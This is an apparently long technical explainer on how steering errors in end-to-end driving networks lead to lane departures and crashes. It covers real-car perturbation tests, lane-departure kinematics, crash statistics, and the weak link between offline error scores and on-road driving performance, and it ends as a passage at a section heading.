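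When the steering command oscillates, the car weaves back and forth across the middle of its lane, endangering traffic on both sides. The danger is greater when a lorry is alongside or the swings grow. A swing that takes the car over the opposite line is the overcorrection in NHTSA's analysis.

### Taking the wrong road

At a fork there are two acceptable paths, and the most dangerous steering angle lies between them. If half the drivers in the training data went left and half went right in images that look alike, the angle with the smallest mean squared error is the average of the left and right angles, which points the car at the divider. The car may also follow an exit lane as if it were the continuation of its own lane, and enter a tight ramp at motorway speed.

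In 8 of the 11 attempts at one roadworks section of the *DrivingBench* course, the models located a diagonal line of cones but misjudged which edge of the lane it marked. Every later steering command directed the car to the wrong side of the cones, however accurately the car carried it out.

At ordinary junctions, current driving models mostly fail without hitting another vehicle. Gao and colleagues sorted the failed turns of six released models by how they ended. The car left the road in 38–48% of them, depending on the simulator, and in one simulator it hit a fixed part of the scene in 95% of these cases. The model was at fault for a collision with another vehicle in only about a tenth of the failed turns. In the simulator with the 95% figure, two of the models most often failed by driving on without turning, and one by stalling. The problem is largely specific to turning. In another simulator,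 four models passed 33–56% of turns but 87–91% of equally long stretches of straight road.

A small heading error at the start of a turn can make the car fail it. Gao and colleagues repeated turns that a model had passed, but rotated the car by 4° at the start of the junction. One model then failed 3 of 17 turns, a second failed 5 of 27 and a third failed 14 of 44. The first two models failed when the car pointed towards the inside of the turn, and the third when it pointed towards the outside. Moving the car 5 cm sideways caused one failure in 176 runs, but this is a much smaller disturbance, because an uncorrected 4° error puts the car about 70 cm off course after 10 m.

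They also tried the reverse on 42 turns that three models had failed by running wide. Rotating each plan by the car's current heading error, typically less than 2°, let 20 of the cars finish without incident. Rotating it by the same angle in a random direction let only one do so. Many of these cars therefore ran wide because the models corrected a small heading error too weakly, which can happen without bad weather.

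Complaints about real cars describe similar manoeuvres. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which opened an investigation of Tesla's supervised driving system, lists cars entering opposing lanes during turns and going straight from turn-only lanes.

### A real Passat with disturbed sensors

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) produced several of these manoeuvres with a full-size car on a public street. They altered only the sensor images, before these reached the driving software. The road, the parked cars and the steering were real.

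The car was a Volkswagen Passat estate driving at a fixed 20 km/h. The street is 450 m long, with two-way traffic, three bends, no junctions and no lane markings. Parked cars stand partly in the right-hand lane. The group tested two driving systems on it. One was a DAVE-2-type camera network trained on 150 drives along the same street. The other used LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, and a conventional chain of programs that detects parked cars and plans a path around them.

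They prepared 72 disturbances, 41 for the camera and 31 for the LiDAR. Sixteen took too long to compute while driving, including the camera versions of rain and fog, so 36 camera and 20 LiDAR disturbances reached the street. Each test began at the highest strength. If the car failed, the group lowered the strength step by step until it passed. They sorted failures into five types:

- **Erratic start:** the steering command jumps so violently from frame to frame that the drive cannot begin.
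- **Understeer:** the car steers too little in a bend and drifts outwards.
- **Oversteer:** the car steers too much and departs sharply from its path.
- **Road departure:** sideways error builds up on a straight stretch until the car leaves its lane.
- **Collision:** the car touches a fixed obstacle, such as a parked car.

In vehicle engineering, unlike here, understeer and oversteer usually mean that the front or the rear tyres lose grip. The Passat probably did not lose grip and most likely went where its wheels pointed. At 20 km/h, even a circle with a radius of 6 m takes a sideways acceleration of about 5 m/s², which tyres on dry asphalt can provide.

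### Which disturbance led to which failure?

Fifteen of the 36 camera disturbances caused a failure at one or more of the five strengths:

| Camera disturbance | Failure, with the strengths at which it occurred |
|---|---|
| Snowflakes | Erratic start (2–5) |
| Second image blended in | Erratic start (3–5) |
| Splatter | Erratic start (4–5) |
| Smoke | Erratic start (5) |
| Parts of the image cut out | Understeer (3), erratic start (4–5) |
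| Sun glare | Understeer (3–5) |
| Darkening | Understeer (5) |
| JPEG compression, glass blur, overlaid objects | Oversteer (3–5 for each) |
| Pixelation, reduced number of colour tones | Oversteer (5 for each) |
| Frost | Oversteer (2), collision (3–5) |
| False colours | Collision (3–5) |
| High-pass filter, which keeps mainly edges | Collision (5) |

The car failed 36 camera runs. It started erratically in 12, oversteered in 12, collided in 7 and understeered in 5. It completed the route with the other 21 disturbances at full strength, including simulated raindrops, extra brightness and most kinds of image noise.

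Oversteer failures were more frequent than understeer failures. Glare and darkening led to understeer, as expected when an image is uninformative, because a network trained on squared error should then output an angle close to its training average, which on most roads is nearly straight. JPEG compression and blur led to oversteer, apparently because they left enough of the image to trigger a strong response in the wrong place. The study does not explain this difference, and another network might well respond differently.

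The LiDAR system failed under 16 of its 20 disturbances, and 30 of its 36 failed runs were collisions. It never had an erratic start, and only one run ended with the car leaving the road. In the runs it completed, it kept at least 94% of its detections of nearby cars. But parked cars briefly disappeared from its data, and Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that these gaps were enough to cause collisions. A separate planning program seems to have prevented the wildest steering, but not collisions with parked cars.

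The car also made errors in some of the camera drives it completed. With raindrops, it averaged 1.11 m from its reference path and had low jitter, meaning that consecutive steering commands differed little. This looks like a sustained bias. Histogram equalisation, which spreads out an image's brightness values, produced the highest jitter of any completed drive, a sign of oscillation. It is hard to tell how much of the sideways error came from the disturbances, because the same network averaged 1.18 m from the path on the full route with no disturbance.

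### The same places, again and again

The camera failures clustered at five places. The first was the start, where weather effects caused most of the erratic starts. Three clusters lay close together in the middle of the route:

- oversteer, to which almost every family of disturbance contributed
- understeer, mostly from weather effects
- collisions in which the car ran wide in a bend, began to recover and then drifted into the cars parked after it

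More collisions clustered near the end of the route, mainly under blur and weather effects. The LiDAR system had its largest cluster of collisions early in its route.

So very different disturbances led to failures at the same spots, and the street's layout partly determined what the group recorded. The collisions after the bend began as mild understeer. If the kerb had been empty, some of those cars might have recovered and passed.

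### Did the offline error predict the failures?

Before driving, the group ran the camera network on a recording of 3,840 images and measured how far each disturbance moved its steering. They then compared this offline error with the failure rate on the street. The rank correlation between mean squared error and failure rate was 0.56, where 1 means the same order on both measures and 0 means no relation. With jitter, it was 0.50. For the LiDAR system, the correlation between lost detections and failure rate was 0.40.

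Lambertenghi and colleagues also listed the five worst combinations of disturbance and strength by offline error, and the five worst by failure rate on the street. No combination appeared on both lists. They conclude that offline measurements do not reliably identify the most harmful disturbances.

The absence of overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds. The car seems to have driven each combination only once. If the failure rate simply records whether that run failed, 36 camera combinations share first place, and any top five among them is arbitrary. Grouping the 36 disturbances by their average offline error gives a more favourable picture:

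| Average offline error (mean squared, in radians²) | Disturbances driven | Caused a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Below 0.5 | 24 | 6 |

An error of 1 on this scale corresponds to roughly 57° at the steering wheel, or 3.6° at the road wheels with a steering ratio of 16. Every disturbance with an error above 1 caused failures at three or four of the five strengths. A low error in the offline test was a much less reliable sign that a disturbance was safe. JPEG compression, overlaid objects and glass blur had average errors of 0.35 or less, yet each caused oversteer at three strengths. The high-pass filter had an error of only 0.10 but caused a collision after the car had completed 96% of the route.

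### Real water, mud and sun

In the last experiment, the group retrained the camera network on its original images plus one disturbed copy of each, with the type and strength of the disturbance chosen at random. They then drove the full street with both the original and the retrained network, three times in each of four real conditions, without adding any artificial disturbance. The original network finished 1 of its 12 runs, and the retrained network finished all 12. On days without these conditions, both finished every run.

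| Condition | How the original network's three runs ended | Average cross-track error, original | Average cross-track error, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet ground | Road departure, collision, finished | 1.84 m | 1.21 m |
| Mud on the windscreen | Oversteer, oversteer, collision | 1.78 m | 1.34 m |
| Sun glare | Three collisions | 2.08 m | 1.12 m |
| Raindrops | Collision, oversteer, oversteer | 1.74 m | 1.47 m |

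The original network completed its shorter route with simulated raindrops at full strength, but real raindrops stopped it every time, after 35–61% of the street. Anyone relying on the simulated raindrops would have considered the network safe in rain.

The comparison is less clear for glare. Two of the three collisions happened about 60 m in, after 13% and 14% of the street. The runs with simulated glare started 70 m further along than the full route, so they never covered that stretch.

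Retraining helped against real water and mud even though the disturbances it used were crude and unrealistic. However, the retrained network also learned from about twice as many images, and there was no comparison network trained for longer on clean images alone. When Gao and colleagues ran such a control for their own retraining on junction data, longer training accounted for most of an apparent gain in one simulator. Longer training may also explain why the retrained Passat network stayed slightly closer to the path in good conditions, at 1.02 m compared with 1.18 m, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 1 and 12 finished runs.

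It is unclear how far the result applies beyond this street. The study used one vehicle and trained and tested both networks on the same street. The group recorded the training drives in autumn and tested in winter, with different cars parked along the kerb, so the networks could not just repeat a memorised path. But they may have relied on particular houses and hedges, and the retrained network might lose much of its advantage on an unfamiliar road.

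The low speed limits the result in another way. At 20 km/h, a car covers 5.6 m in a second, so later outputs have time to correct a wrong one. At 100 km/h, the same angle error produces 25 times the sideways acceleration as long as the tyres grip. Some of the disturbances the Passat got through might have taken it off the road at that speed.

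## How large must a steering error be to take the car out of its lane?

At motorway speed, a steady error of less than a tenth of a degree at the front wheels can take a car out of its lane in under two seconds. At 20 mph, the error must be nearly a degree to do this in the same time. Both figures can be calculated from just the car's speed, its wheelbase, the duration of the error and how far the car can move sideways before it leaves the lane.

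The example throughout uses the simulated road and car from Ghalan and colleagues. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car is 2.164 m wide, so a centred car has 0.668 m of space on each side, called the lane budget. The car's wheelbase is 3.005 m.

### From an angle to a sideways offset

The kinematic bicycle model treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another, and assumes that each rolls exactly in the direction it points. Suppose the car should be going straight, but its front wheels are off by a constant angle d, in radians (one radian is 57.3°). The speed is v and the wheelbase is L.

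1. The car turns at a rate of v·tan(d)/L. For small angles tan(d) is almost equal to d, so the rate is v·d/L.
2. After t seconds, the car points away from the lane direction by v·d·t/L. This is its heading error.
3. The heading error turns part of the forward speed into sideways speed, which is v times the heading error, or v²·d·t/L.
4. The sideways speed grows evenly from zero, so its average over T seconds is half its final value. Multiplying that average by T gives the offset:

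y = v²T²d / (2L)

A steering error of 0.84° (0.0147 radians) turns a car travelling at 8.94 m/s (20 mph) by 2.5° per second. After 1.85 seconds, the car points 4.6° away from the lane direction, is moving sideways at 0.72 m/s, and has drifted 0.668 m to the edge of its lane.

Setting y equal to the lane budget b and solving for d gives the largest tolerable error, d = 2Lb / (v²T²). The table uses T = 1.85 s and a steering ratio of 16.

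| Speed | Tolerable error at the road wheels | The same at the steering wheel | Time for a 1° road-wheel error to use up the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.94 m/s (20 mph) | 0.84° | 13.5° | 1.7 s |
| 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) | 0.35° | 5.6° | 1.1 s |
| 22.2 m/s (80 km/h) | 0.14° | 2.2° | 0.7 s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 0.075° | 1.2° | 0.5 s |

The car's sideways offset grows with the square of its speed, because a faster car changes heading more quickly for the same wheel angle and also moves sideways more quickly for the same heading error. The offset also grows with the square of the steering error's duration, because the heading error builds up over time and the offset builds up from the heading error.

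A 1° error uses up the 0.668 m margin within the lane after about 15 m at any speed, and a faster car covers that distance sooner. Moving 0.668 m sideways in 1.85 s takes an acceleration of 0.39 m/s², about 4% of the acceleration of gravity (g), which passengers may hardly notice.

The tolerance depends heavily on T, the duration of the error, which Ghalan and colleagues fitted to their highway laps. If an error lasts one second, the tolerance rises to 2.9° at 20 mph and 0.26° at 30 m/s. If it lasts three seconds, the tolerance falls to 0.32° at 20 mph and 0.03° at 30 m/s.

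The lane budget, the distance a car can drift sideways before leaving its lane, matters less because the steering tolerance is only proportional to it. *Drift with Devil* (2020), a study of attacks on the positioning systems of automated cars, uses budgets of 0.295 m on local roads and 0.745 m on highways. With the example car's wheelbase, the steering tolerance is 0.37° at 20 mph on the narrow local road and 0.083° at 30 m/s on the highway.

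A tolerance in degrees therefore means little without a speed and a duration. *Incorporating Orientations into End-to-end Driving Model for Steering Control* (2021) counts a predicted angle as accurate if it is within 5° of the human driver's, and cites earlier work that allowed 6°. A constant 5° error in the steering-wheel angle takes the example car out of its lane in 3.0 s at 20 mph and 0.9 s at 30 m/s. The same error in the road-wheel angle takes it out in 0.8 s and 0.2 s. A network could be within 5° on every image and still be unable to keep a car in its lane.

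### Why a spike does less than a bias

The front wheels turn too slowly to follow a brief, large spike in the steering command. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018) limits the front wheels of its simulated car to turning 0.5 radians, or 29°, per second. At that rate, they turn less than 1° during one frame at 30 frames per second, and then they have to turn back. Even a very large wrong command that lasts one frame therefore has about the same effect as a 1° error lasting one frame.

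At 20 mph, such a spike changes the car's heading by 0.1°. If nothing corrects the heading, the car is 3 cm off its line 1.85 seconds later. At 30 m/s (67 mph), the heading changes by 0.33° and the car is 32 cm off its line after the same time, almost half the distance it can drift before leaving its lane. A constant steering error of 0.1° at 30 m/s takes the car out of its lane in 1.6 seconds.

So a spike in the steering output can matter at motorway speed, but the network can correct the heading over dozens of later frames. Similarly, *LSM* (2024), a safety measure for lane detection, lowers a system's score for sideways accuracy only if the detected lane centre stays wrong over a minimum continuous distance.

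The tolerances in the table are somewhat generous because a bias also leaves a heading error. At the end of the 1.85 seconds, the car is moving sideways at 0.72 m/s, and it would continue over the line if the wheels were only straightened. It has to steer back, which takes room. If the correction is as strong as the original error, it must begin when the car has used half the available sideways distance, after about 1.3 s.

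### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the car starts in the middle of the lane and parallel to it. The lane-keeping assistants that Wang and colleagues recorded were up to about 0.15 m off centre in normal conditions. Starting 0.15 m closer to the line that the car drifts towards reduces the tolerable steering error by 22%, to 0.65° at 20 mph and 0.058° at 30 m/s. An initial heading error is worse because the car is already moving sideways when the steering error begins.

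When a car turns relative to the lane, its front corner reaches the line before its middle has moved the full sideways distance available. *VLM-CASE* (2026), which calculates safety margins for automated cars, accounts for this by adding half the car's length times the sine of the heading error. The formula above also leaves out part of the car's sideways movement because it describes the middle of the rear axle. If the front bumper is 0.85 m ahead of the front axle, the corner touches the line after 1.85 s with a steering error of only 0.57° at 20 mph or 0.066° at 30 m/s. These corrections make a larger difference at low speed because the car leaves its lane at a steeper angle.

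In a gentle bend, the formula still works if d is the difference between the network's steering angle and the angle the bend requires. If the network steers straight ahead, d is the whole of the required angle. A motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 m requires only 0.17° at the road wheels, but a car that goes straight on at 30 m/s reaches the edge of its lane in 1.2 s. In tight bends, the small-angle approximations become poor, and turning already uses some of the tyres' grip.

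Actuator lag, the time the steering motor needs to turn the wheels, delays both the wrong command and its correction. Delaying the wrong command helps, but the car is already moving sideways when the correction comes. At 0.72 m/s, the car drifts another 0.14 m sideways during a lag of 0.2 s.

**Corrections by the model itself.** As the car drifts, the camera image changes, and a well-trained network steers back towards the centre. If this correction accelerates the car by 1 m/s² for each metre of offset, which is about what returning within two seconds requires, it cancels the table's bias of 0.39 m/s² when the car is 0.39 m off centre. The car could then stay at that offset indefinitely without leaving its lane. T can be treated as a rough stand-in for all the network's corrections, so a value fitted to one network may not suit another. The fog that causes the bias may also weaken the correction.

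### Understeer and tyre slip

A rolling tyre produces sideways force only if it points slightly away from its direction of travel, and the angle between the two is called the slip angle. If the front and rear slip angles are equal, the car needs the same steering angle for a given curve at any speed. The Contact Patch, a website on vehicle dynamics, calls this neutral steer. In ordinary driving, most passenger cars have larger slip angles at the front than at the rear, so they turn less than the kinematic model predicts. This is understeer in the engineering sense.

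The usual correction has one extra quantity, the characteristic speed c, at which a steady steering angle turns the car half as quickly as it would without understeer. The offset becomes:

y = v²T²d / (2L(1 + v²/c²))

With an assumed but plausible c of 25 m/s, the tolerable error rises only from 0.84° to 0.95° at 20 mph, but from 0.075° to 0.18° at 30 m/s. A 1° error at 30 m/s uses up the car's margin within the lane in about 0.8 s instead of 0.5 s. The tolerable error also no longer shrinks with the square of speed, and for an error lasting 1.85 s it never falls below 0.11° at any speed. The correction describes a steady turn, which a real car takes a few tenths of a second to settle into, so a brief error moves the car even less than the correction predicts.

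Understeer thus reduces the effect of a wrong steering angle on a straight road. In a bend, it makes the correct angle increase with speed, which a network has to learn from its training data.

Tyre behaviour becomes harder to predict as the turn gets sharper. Polack and colleagues say the kinematic model should be limited to sideways accelerations below 0.5·μ·g, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road. With μ = 0.8, that is about 3.9 m/s². The tolerable errors in the table produce only a tenth of this. The 1° error at 30 m/s exceeds the limit, since without understeer it would produce 5.2 m/s², so the half second in the table is best read as a lower limit.

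More detailed vehicle models have limits too. In *Model Validity in Observers*, Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle (2025) compared four of them with measurements from an Audi A6 driven in Braunschweig and on a test track. Every 0.02 seconds they reset each model to the car's measured state and checked its next prediction. On drives that exceeded 0.5 g sideways, the average error in sideways speed rose by 90% for the model with the simplest tyres and by 31–71% for the others, while the error in turning rate rose by about a tenth at most. The small rise in turning-rate error is fairly reassuring for calculating lane departure, which depends mainly on turning rate, but the resets kept errors from adding up as they would over two seconds.

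### What a wet road changes

The friction coefficient μ also limits the car's sideways acceleration, to about μ·g on a level road. TriboNet, a website on friction research, gives typical values of 0.8 for dry asphalt and 0.6 for wet. *Influence of Thin Waterfilm on Skid Resistance* mentions friction losses of 30–40% and describes a critical water depth above which friction drops sharply.

A tyre grips a wet road less at higher speed because it has less time to push the water aside. The car magazine AutoSpeed reports that in 1.3 mm of water, a new tyre's friction coefficient fell from just under 1.2 at about 30 km/h to 0.6 at about 130 km/h. With the tread worn to 1.6 mm, the same type of tyre had a coefficient of only 0.1 at 100 km/h.

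A small steering bias can still take the car out of its lane. Drifting out in 1.85 s takes a sideways acceleration of 0.04 g, which even the worn tyre could provide. A wet road makes a difference when the command is sharp. By the kinematic model, a road-wheel angle of 1.3° at 30 m/s requires 0.69 g, which tyres could just provide on dry asphalt, but on wet asphalt they would slide. Understeer raises the angle at which this happens, but a large enough command still reaches the limit.

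At 30 m/s, a command of 5° would put the car on a circle with a radius of 34 m, which would require a lateral acceleration of 2.7 g. On wet asphalt, the tightest possible radius at that speed is about 150 m. If the front tyres slide first, the car follows a much wider arc than the wheels indicate, and it may dart sideways when they grip again. If the rear tyres slide first, the car can spin.

Braking reduces the grip available for steering. *VLM-CASE* gives the remaining sideways acceleration as √((μg)² − a²), where a is the braking deceleration. On wet asphalt with μ = 0.6, braking at 5 m/s² reduces the available sideways acceleration from 5.9 to 3.1 m/s². On dry asphalt, the same braking would leave 6.0 m/s². A driver who brakes hard after noticing a steering error may therefore have too little grip left to steer back.

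Poor grip also makes the car drift farther, though often by less than a late reaction does. *VLM-CASE* splits the sideways drift into the distance the car covers before the correction begins and the distance it then takes to stop the drift. A car at 30 m/s that points 1° off the lane direction moves sideways at 0.52 m/s. If the correction begins after half a second, the car has drifted 26 cm. Stopping the drift then takes at least another 2 cm on wet asphalt, or 14 cm where the friction coefficient is 0.1.

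### From leaving the lane to crashing

A car that crosses a lane line may hit nothing. RSAPv3, a program that road engineers use to compare roadside designs, treats the risk as a chain of probabilities:

P(injury) = P(leaving the road) × P(crash, if it leaves) × P(injury, if it crashes)

The National Academies explain that the program estimates each part separately and assumes that the parts are independent. The offset formula helps only with the first part, and only partly, because a car can leave its lane without leaving the road. On the highway in *Drift with Devil*, the car touches the line when it drifts 0.745 m and passes the outer edge of the shoulder at 1.945 m. Under a constant error, the longer distance takes only 1.6 times as long, so a car that reaches the line in 1.85 s is off the shoulder about 1.1 s later.

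Human drivers seem to stray over the road's edge line far more often than they crash from leaving the road. The National Academies' *Roadside Encroachment Database and Analysis* (2025) used data from instrumented cars in everyday traffic. Drivers strayed more than one foot (0.3 m) over the edge line 106 times per million miles on two-lane undivided roads and 171 times on four-lane divided roads. In Washington State, according to the same publication, crashes in which a vehicle left the road occurred 1.32 times per million miles on rural two-lane roads, 0.56 times on rural four-lane freeways and 0.74 times on urban four-lane freeways.

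Dividing the departure rate by the crash rate gives about 80 departures per crash on two-lane roads and 230–300 on four-lane roads. These ratios are very rough because the departures and crashes come from different drivers on different roads, and the instrumented group included unusually many teenagers and older people. The National Academies also list much higher departure rates when they break down the same driving data by lane width, which would mean even fewer crashes per departure.

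Ali, Terranova and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data*, found about 0.3 million lane and road departures in 36 million miles. Their lower estimates are 2.7 crashes per million miles from unintended road departures and 0.8 from unintended lane departures. That is roughly one crash per 2,400 departures, even though they counted as a crash any unplanned departure from the travel surface by at least one tyre. They probably included many smaller crossings than the National Academies did, which would explain much of the difference between the two results.

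A steering network's bias is probably more dangerous than these numbers indicate. Most lane departures by human drivers end quickly because the driver notices and steers back. A network that drifts because of fog may keep drifting, and the danger then depends on how soon something else intervenes.

### Traffic, roadside and angle

The same steering error is more dangerous in heavier traffic. Suppose a car on a two-lane road strays into the oncoming lane for two seconds, and 300 vehicles an hour come the other way at the same speed as the car. The car meets one every six seconds on average, so the chance of meeting one during those two seconds is about 28%. With 30 vehicles an hour, it is about 3%. In either case, the oncoming driver may still swerve or brake.

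The risk of a departure crash also varies with the road's design and speed limit. In the Washington data, bends with a radius of up to 500 feet (152 m) had 264% more departure crashes than straight sections, after the National Academies accounted for traffic and other features. Bends with a radius of 152–853 m had 34% more. Roads with shoulders no wider than 4 feet had 10% more crashes than those with shoulders of 4–10 feet, and roads with speed limits of at least 50 mph had 28% more than those with lower limits. These figures combine the chance of leaving the road with the chance of hitting something afterwards, so they do not show how dangerous a given departure is.

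The angle at which a car leaves its lane affects how much room it has to recover. In the example, a bias that barely exceeds the tolerance takes the car over the line at an angle of 4.6° at 20 mph and 1.4° at 30 m/s. The 1.4° angle is typical of ordinary drifting, since Ali and colleagues found that most departures were between 0° and 2°. Crashes and near-crashes had larger angles and lower speeds. In the National Academies' detailed crash records, the median angle at which cars left the road was 11°, and 15% left at 5° or less.

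The records contain only crashes, so they can't show how likely a car is to crash at each angle, or that a shallow drift is safe. Some of the larger angles come from skids. Ali and colleagues found that the driver had lost control before 69% of the lane-departure crashes and 22% of the road-departure crashes. A sharp wrong command on a wet road could cause such a crash.

### From crash to injury

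The angle has a large effect on a collision with a barrier because the barrier has to stop only the car's sideways movement. At 30 m/s, a car that hits a barrier at 1.4° has a sideways speed of 0.7 m/s. At 12°, the median impact angle for cars in the National Academies' records, its sideways speed is 6.2 m/s and its sideways energy is about 75 times as great. But a tree or pole in the car's path can stop it from nearly its full speed even after a very gentle drift, and trees and poles were typical of the first objects that passenger vehicles struck.

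About 20% of deaths in motor vehicle crashes result from a vehicle leaving the road and hitting a fixed object, according to *Fatality Facts 2024* from IIHS, an American insurance industry research institute. But only about 0.6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were fatal (36,297 of 6.18 million, according to NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*). That average covers everything from parking bumps to head-on collisions, so it would be misleading to apply it to a car that leaves its lane at speed.

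A head-on collision can cause serious injury at a much lower speed than most other impacts. So when a detected lane is too far off and extends into an oncoming one, *EPSM* (2025), a safety measure for the perception systems of automated cars, bases its score on the speed at which the two vehicles could collide. The score, between 0 and 1, ranks errors by their likely harm better than degrees or metres alone, but it is not a probability of injury.

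There appears to be no general curve for converting degrees of steering error into crash risk. A useful one would have to account for at least the car's speed, how long the error lasts, the room between the car and the lane line, tire grip, nearby traffic and the roadside. For a particular car and route, developers could estimate the risk by simulating many drives with the same error. For steering networks in general, physics gives a fairly good estimate of when an uncorrected error takes the car over the line, but only a rough idea of what happens after that.

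## Does a model's average error on recorded images predict crashes?

A model's average error on recorded images predicts crashes only weakly. Whether a car leaves its lane depends on how long a steering error lasts and in which direction it points, and the average measures neither. Networks with a very large average error have mostly driven badly, but some with a small average error have driven disastrously too, while others have driven well.

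### The same average, different drives

Suppose a recording has n images, and e is the network's steering angle minus the human driver's angle for one image. The two usual scores are:

mean absolute error = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

mean squared error = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n

Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 4° counts as much as sixteen errors of 1°. Neither score depends on the signs of the errors or their order.

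The table applies them to the example car used for the offset formula, on a straight road at 80 km/h. The errors are at the road wheels, and each listed value lasts a quarter of a second unless the row gives another time. Every row covers two seconds, during which the network makes no correction.

| Errors | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2° throughout | 0.2° | 0.04 | Leaves the lane after 1.5 s |
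| +0.2° for one second, then −0.2° for one second | 0.2° | 0.04 | Ends 57 cm off centre |
| +0.2°, −0.2°, −0.2°, +0.2°, then the same again | 0.2° | 0.04 | Never more than 4 cm off centre |
| +0.4°, −0.4°, −0.4°, +0.4°, then the same again | 0.4° | 0.16 | Never more than 8 cm off centre |

The first three drives have identical scores. The last drive has the worst scores, but the car stays near the middle of its lane. Averaging the errors with their signs would reveal the steady bias in the first drive but not the problem in the second, where the signed average is zero and the car nearly leaves the lane.

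### How errors feed back

The table treats the errors as fixed in advance. When a network drives, each error also changes what the camera sees next:

1. A small error turns the car slightly, and after a second it is, say, 30 cm left of centre and points a degree off the lane direction.
2. The lane lines now appear shifted and slanted in the image.
3. The training data contain few such views, because human drivers were seldom in that position, so the network's next output is less reliable.
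4. A larger error moves the car further away, to a view that is rarer still.

A good network breaks the loop at the third step by steering back. An offline test never gets to the second step.

In the worst case, a network never recovers from an error while driving. Suppose such a network makes one harmful error, lasting one second, per 1,000 seconds of familiar views. An offline test on a 60-second recording finds 0.06 seconds of bad steering on average. In a 60-second drive, an error leads to bad steering for the rest of the drive, which is 30 seconds on average, so the expected total is about 1.8 seconds. Doubling the length doubles the offline figure but about quadruples the driving figure. Real networks recover from most errors, so the gap between the two figures is smaller and depends on how well they recover.

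Gao and colleagues trained a model to counter this feedback. They started from comma.ai's lane-keeping model, which is not designed for turns at junctions and passed 19% of them in AlpaSim, a simulator built from recordings of real drives. Training on positions that human drivers had been in raised the pass rate to 51%. They then let the model drive, labelled each position it reached with a path back to the human driver's line, and trained on those positions too, which raised the pass rate to 76%. When they left out the samples from the model's own driving, its pass rate was 9 to 15 percentage points lower, depending on the simulator.

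### Forty-five networks in a simulated town

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) made an early large comparison of offline scores with driving performance in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator, varying the training data, network depth and training method. A program with full knowledge of the town controlled the throttle and brakes. At several points during training, they scored each network on recorded images and then had it drive 25 trips to set destinations in a town and weather absent from its training data.

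Among the better half of the networks by offline score, the correlation between mean squared error and the share of completed trips was only 0.39 (ignoring the sign), where 1 would be a perfect relation. Leaving out the worst half tends to lower a correlation because it narrows the range of scores, but a developer would be choosing from the better half anyway.

Codevilla and colleagues found that two networks had the same mean squared error of 0.0066 in the new town, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. In another pair with similar offline accuracy, one network crashed in every trial, while the other completed most of them. Their outputs looked equally good over most of the recording, but the first network made one large, short error in a turn. When it drove, it typically crashed because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

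Other ways of scoring the same images did somewhat better, with correlations of 0.61 for mean absolute error and 0.65 for a score based only on the network's choice of left, straight or right. Adding up the signed errors over consecutive frames did not help. This surprised the group, because the sum should reveal a sustained bias, and they offer no explanation. Badly timed turns may have ended more trips than slow drifts did. Another possible reason is that the sum still uses images from the human's drive, so it leaves out the network's corrections.

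Changing the images helped more. Adding images from cameras facing 30° to the left and right raised the correlation for mean squared error from 0.39 to 0.77. This fits the feedback explanation, because images facing away from the driver's course test whether a network can steer back to it.

An average also hides poor performance in rare situations. Codevilla and colleagues compared three models on real dashboard videos. The models chose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. All three were right on about 90% of the frames where the road went straight, but in turns their accuracies were 32%, 49% and 51%. Over all frames, the accuracies were 78%, 82% and 83%, so the gap between the worst and best models was 5 percentage points, compared with 19 in turns.

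### When the two tests disagree

Ul Haq and colleagues compared the verdicts of the two tests on the same simulated situation. In their first study, with 50 scenarios and two networks from the Udacity contest, the verdicts differed in 44% of scenarios for one network and 34% for the other. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, extended this to 90 scenarios and three networks:

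| Network | Passed both | Failed both | Passed offline only | Passed driving only | Verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 | 60.0% |

The limits were again a mean absolute error of 2.5° offline and about a metre from the lane centre in the driving test. The 2021 paper chose 2.5° because an error of that size moves a car a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct if the car's *heading* is 2.5° off. If its front wheels are 2.5° off, the heading error keeps growing, and a car with a 3 m wheelbase moves about 3.7 m sideways in that time, so the matching limit would be about 0.7°. If the angles are steering-wheel angles, the 2.5° limit is instead too strict. Some of the disagreement between the two tests may therefore come from mismatched limits.

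The rank correlation between the offline error and the largest distance from the lane centre does not depend on these limits, and it was below 0.5 for all three networks. It may still understate the relation a little, because the group recorded every distance above 1.5 m as 1.5 m, which gave many failed drives the same value.

In the drive where every error stayed under 1°, the car still strayed more than 1.5 m, and the group attributes this to small errors adding up. That can happen even if the errors don't grow as the car reaches unfamiliar views. At 30 km/h, a steady error of 1° at the front wheels moves a car 1.5 m sideways in 2.7 seconds.

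The first study found no scenario that failed offline and passed in driving. The second found two, both close to the limits, and the researchers say the cars would have strayed further on longer roads. The near absence of exceptions is partly due to how often the cars failed. They failed 80–84% of all the driving tests, so most offline failures would have coincided with a driving failure anyway. A large offline error was still a bad sign, because if the two tests were unrelated, about 12 of the 76 offline failures in the second study would have passed in driving, and only 2 did.

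The group also searched for conditions in which the offline test, which needs fewer resources, could replace the driving test. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, no rule based on the road, weather or surroundings was more than 71% accurate at predicting whether the two tests would agree.

### Large offline errors that did no harm

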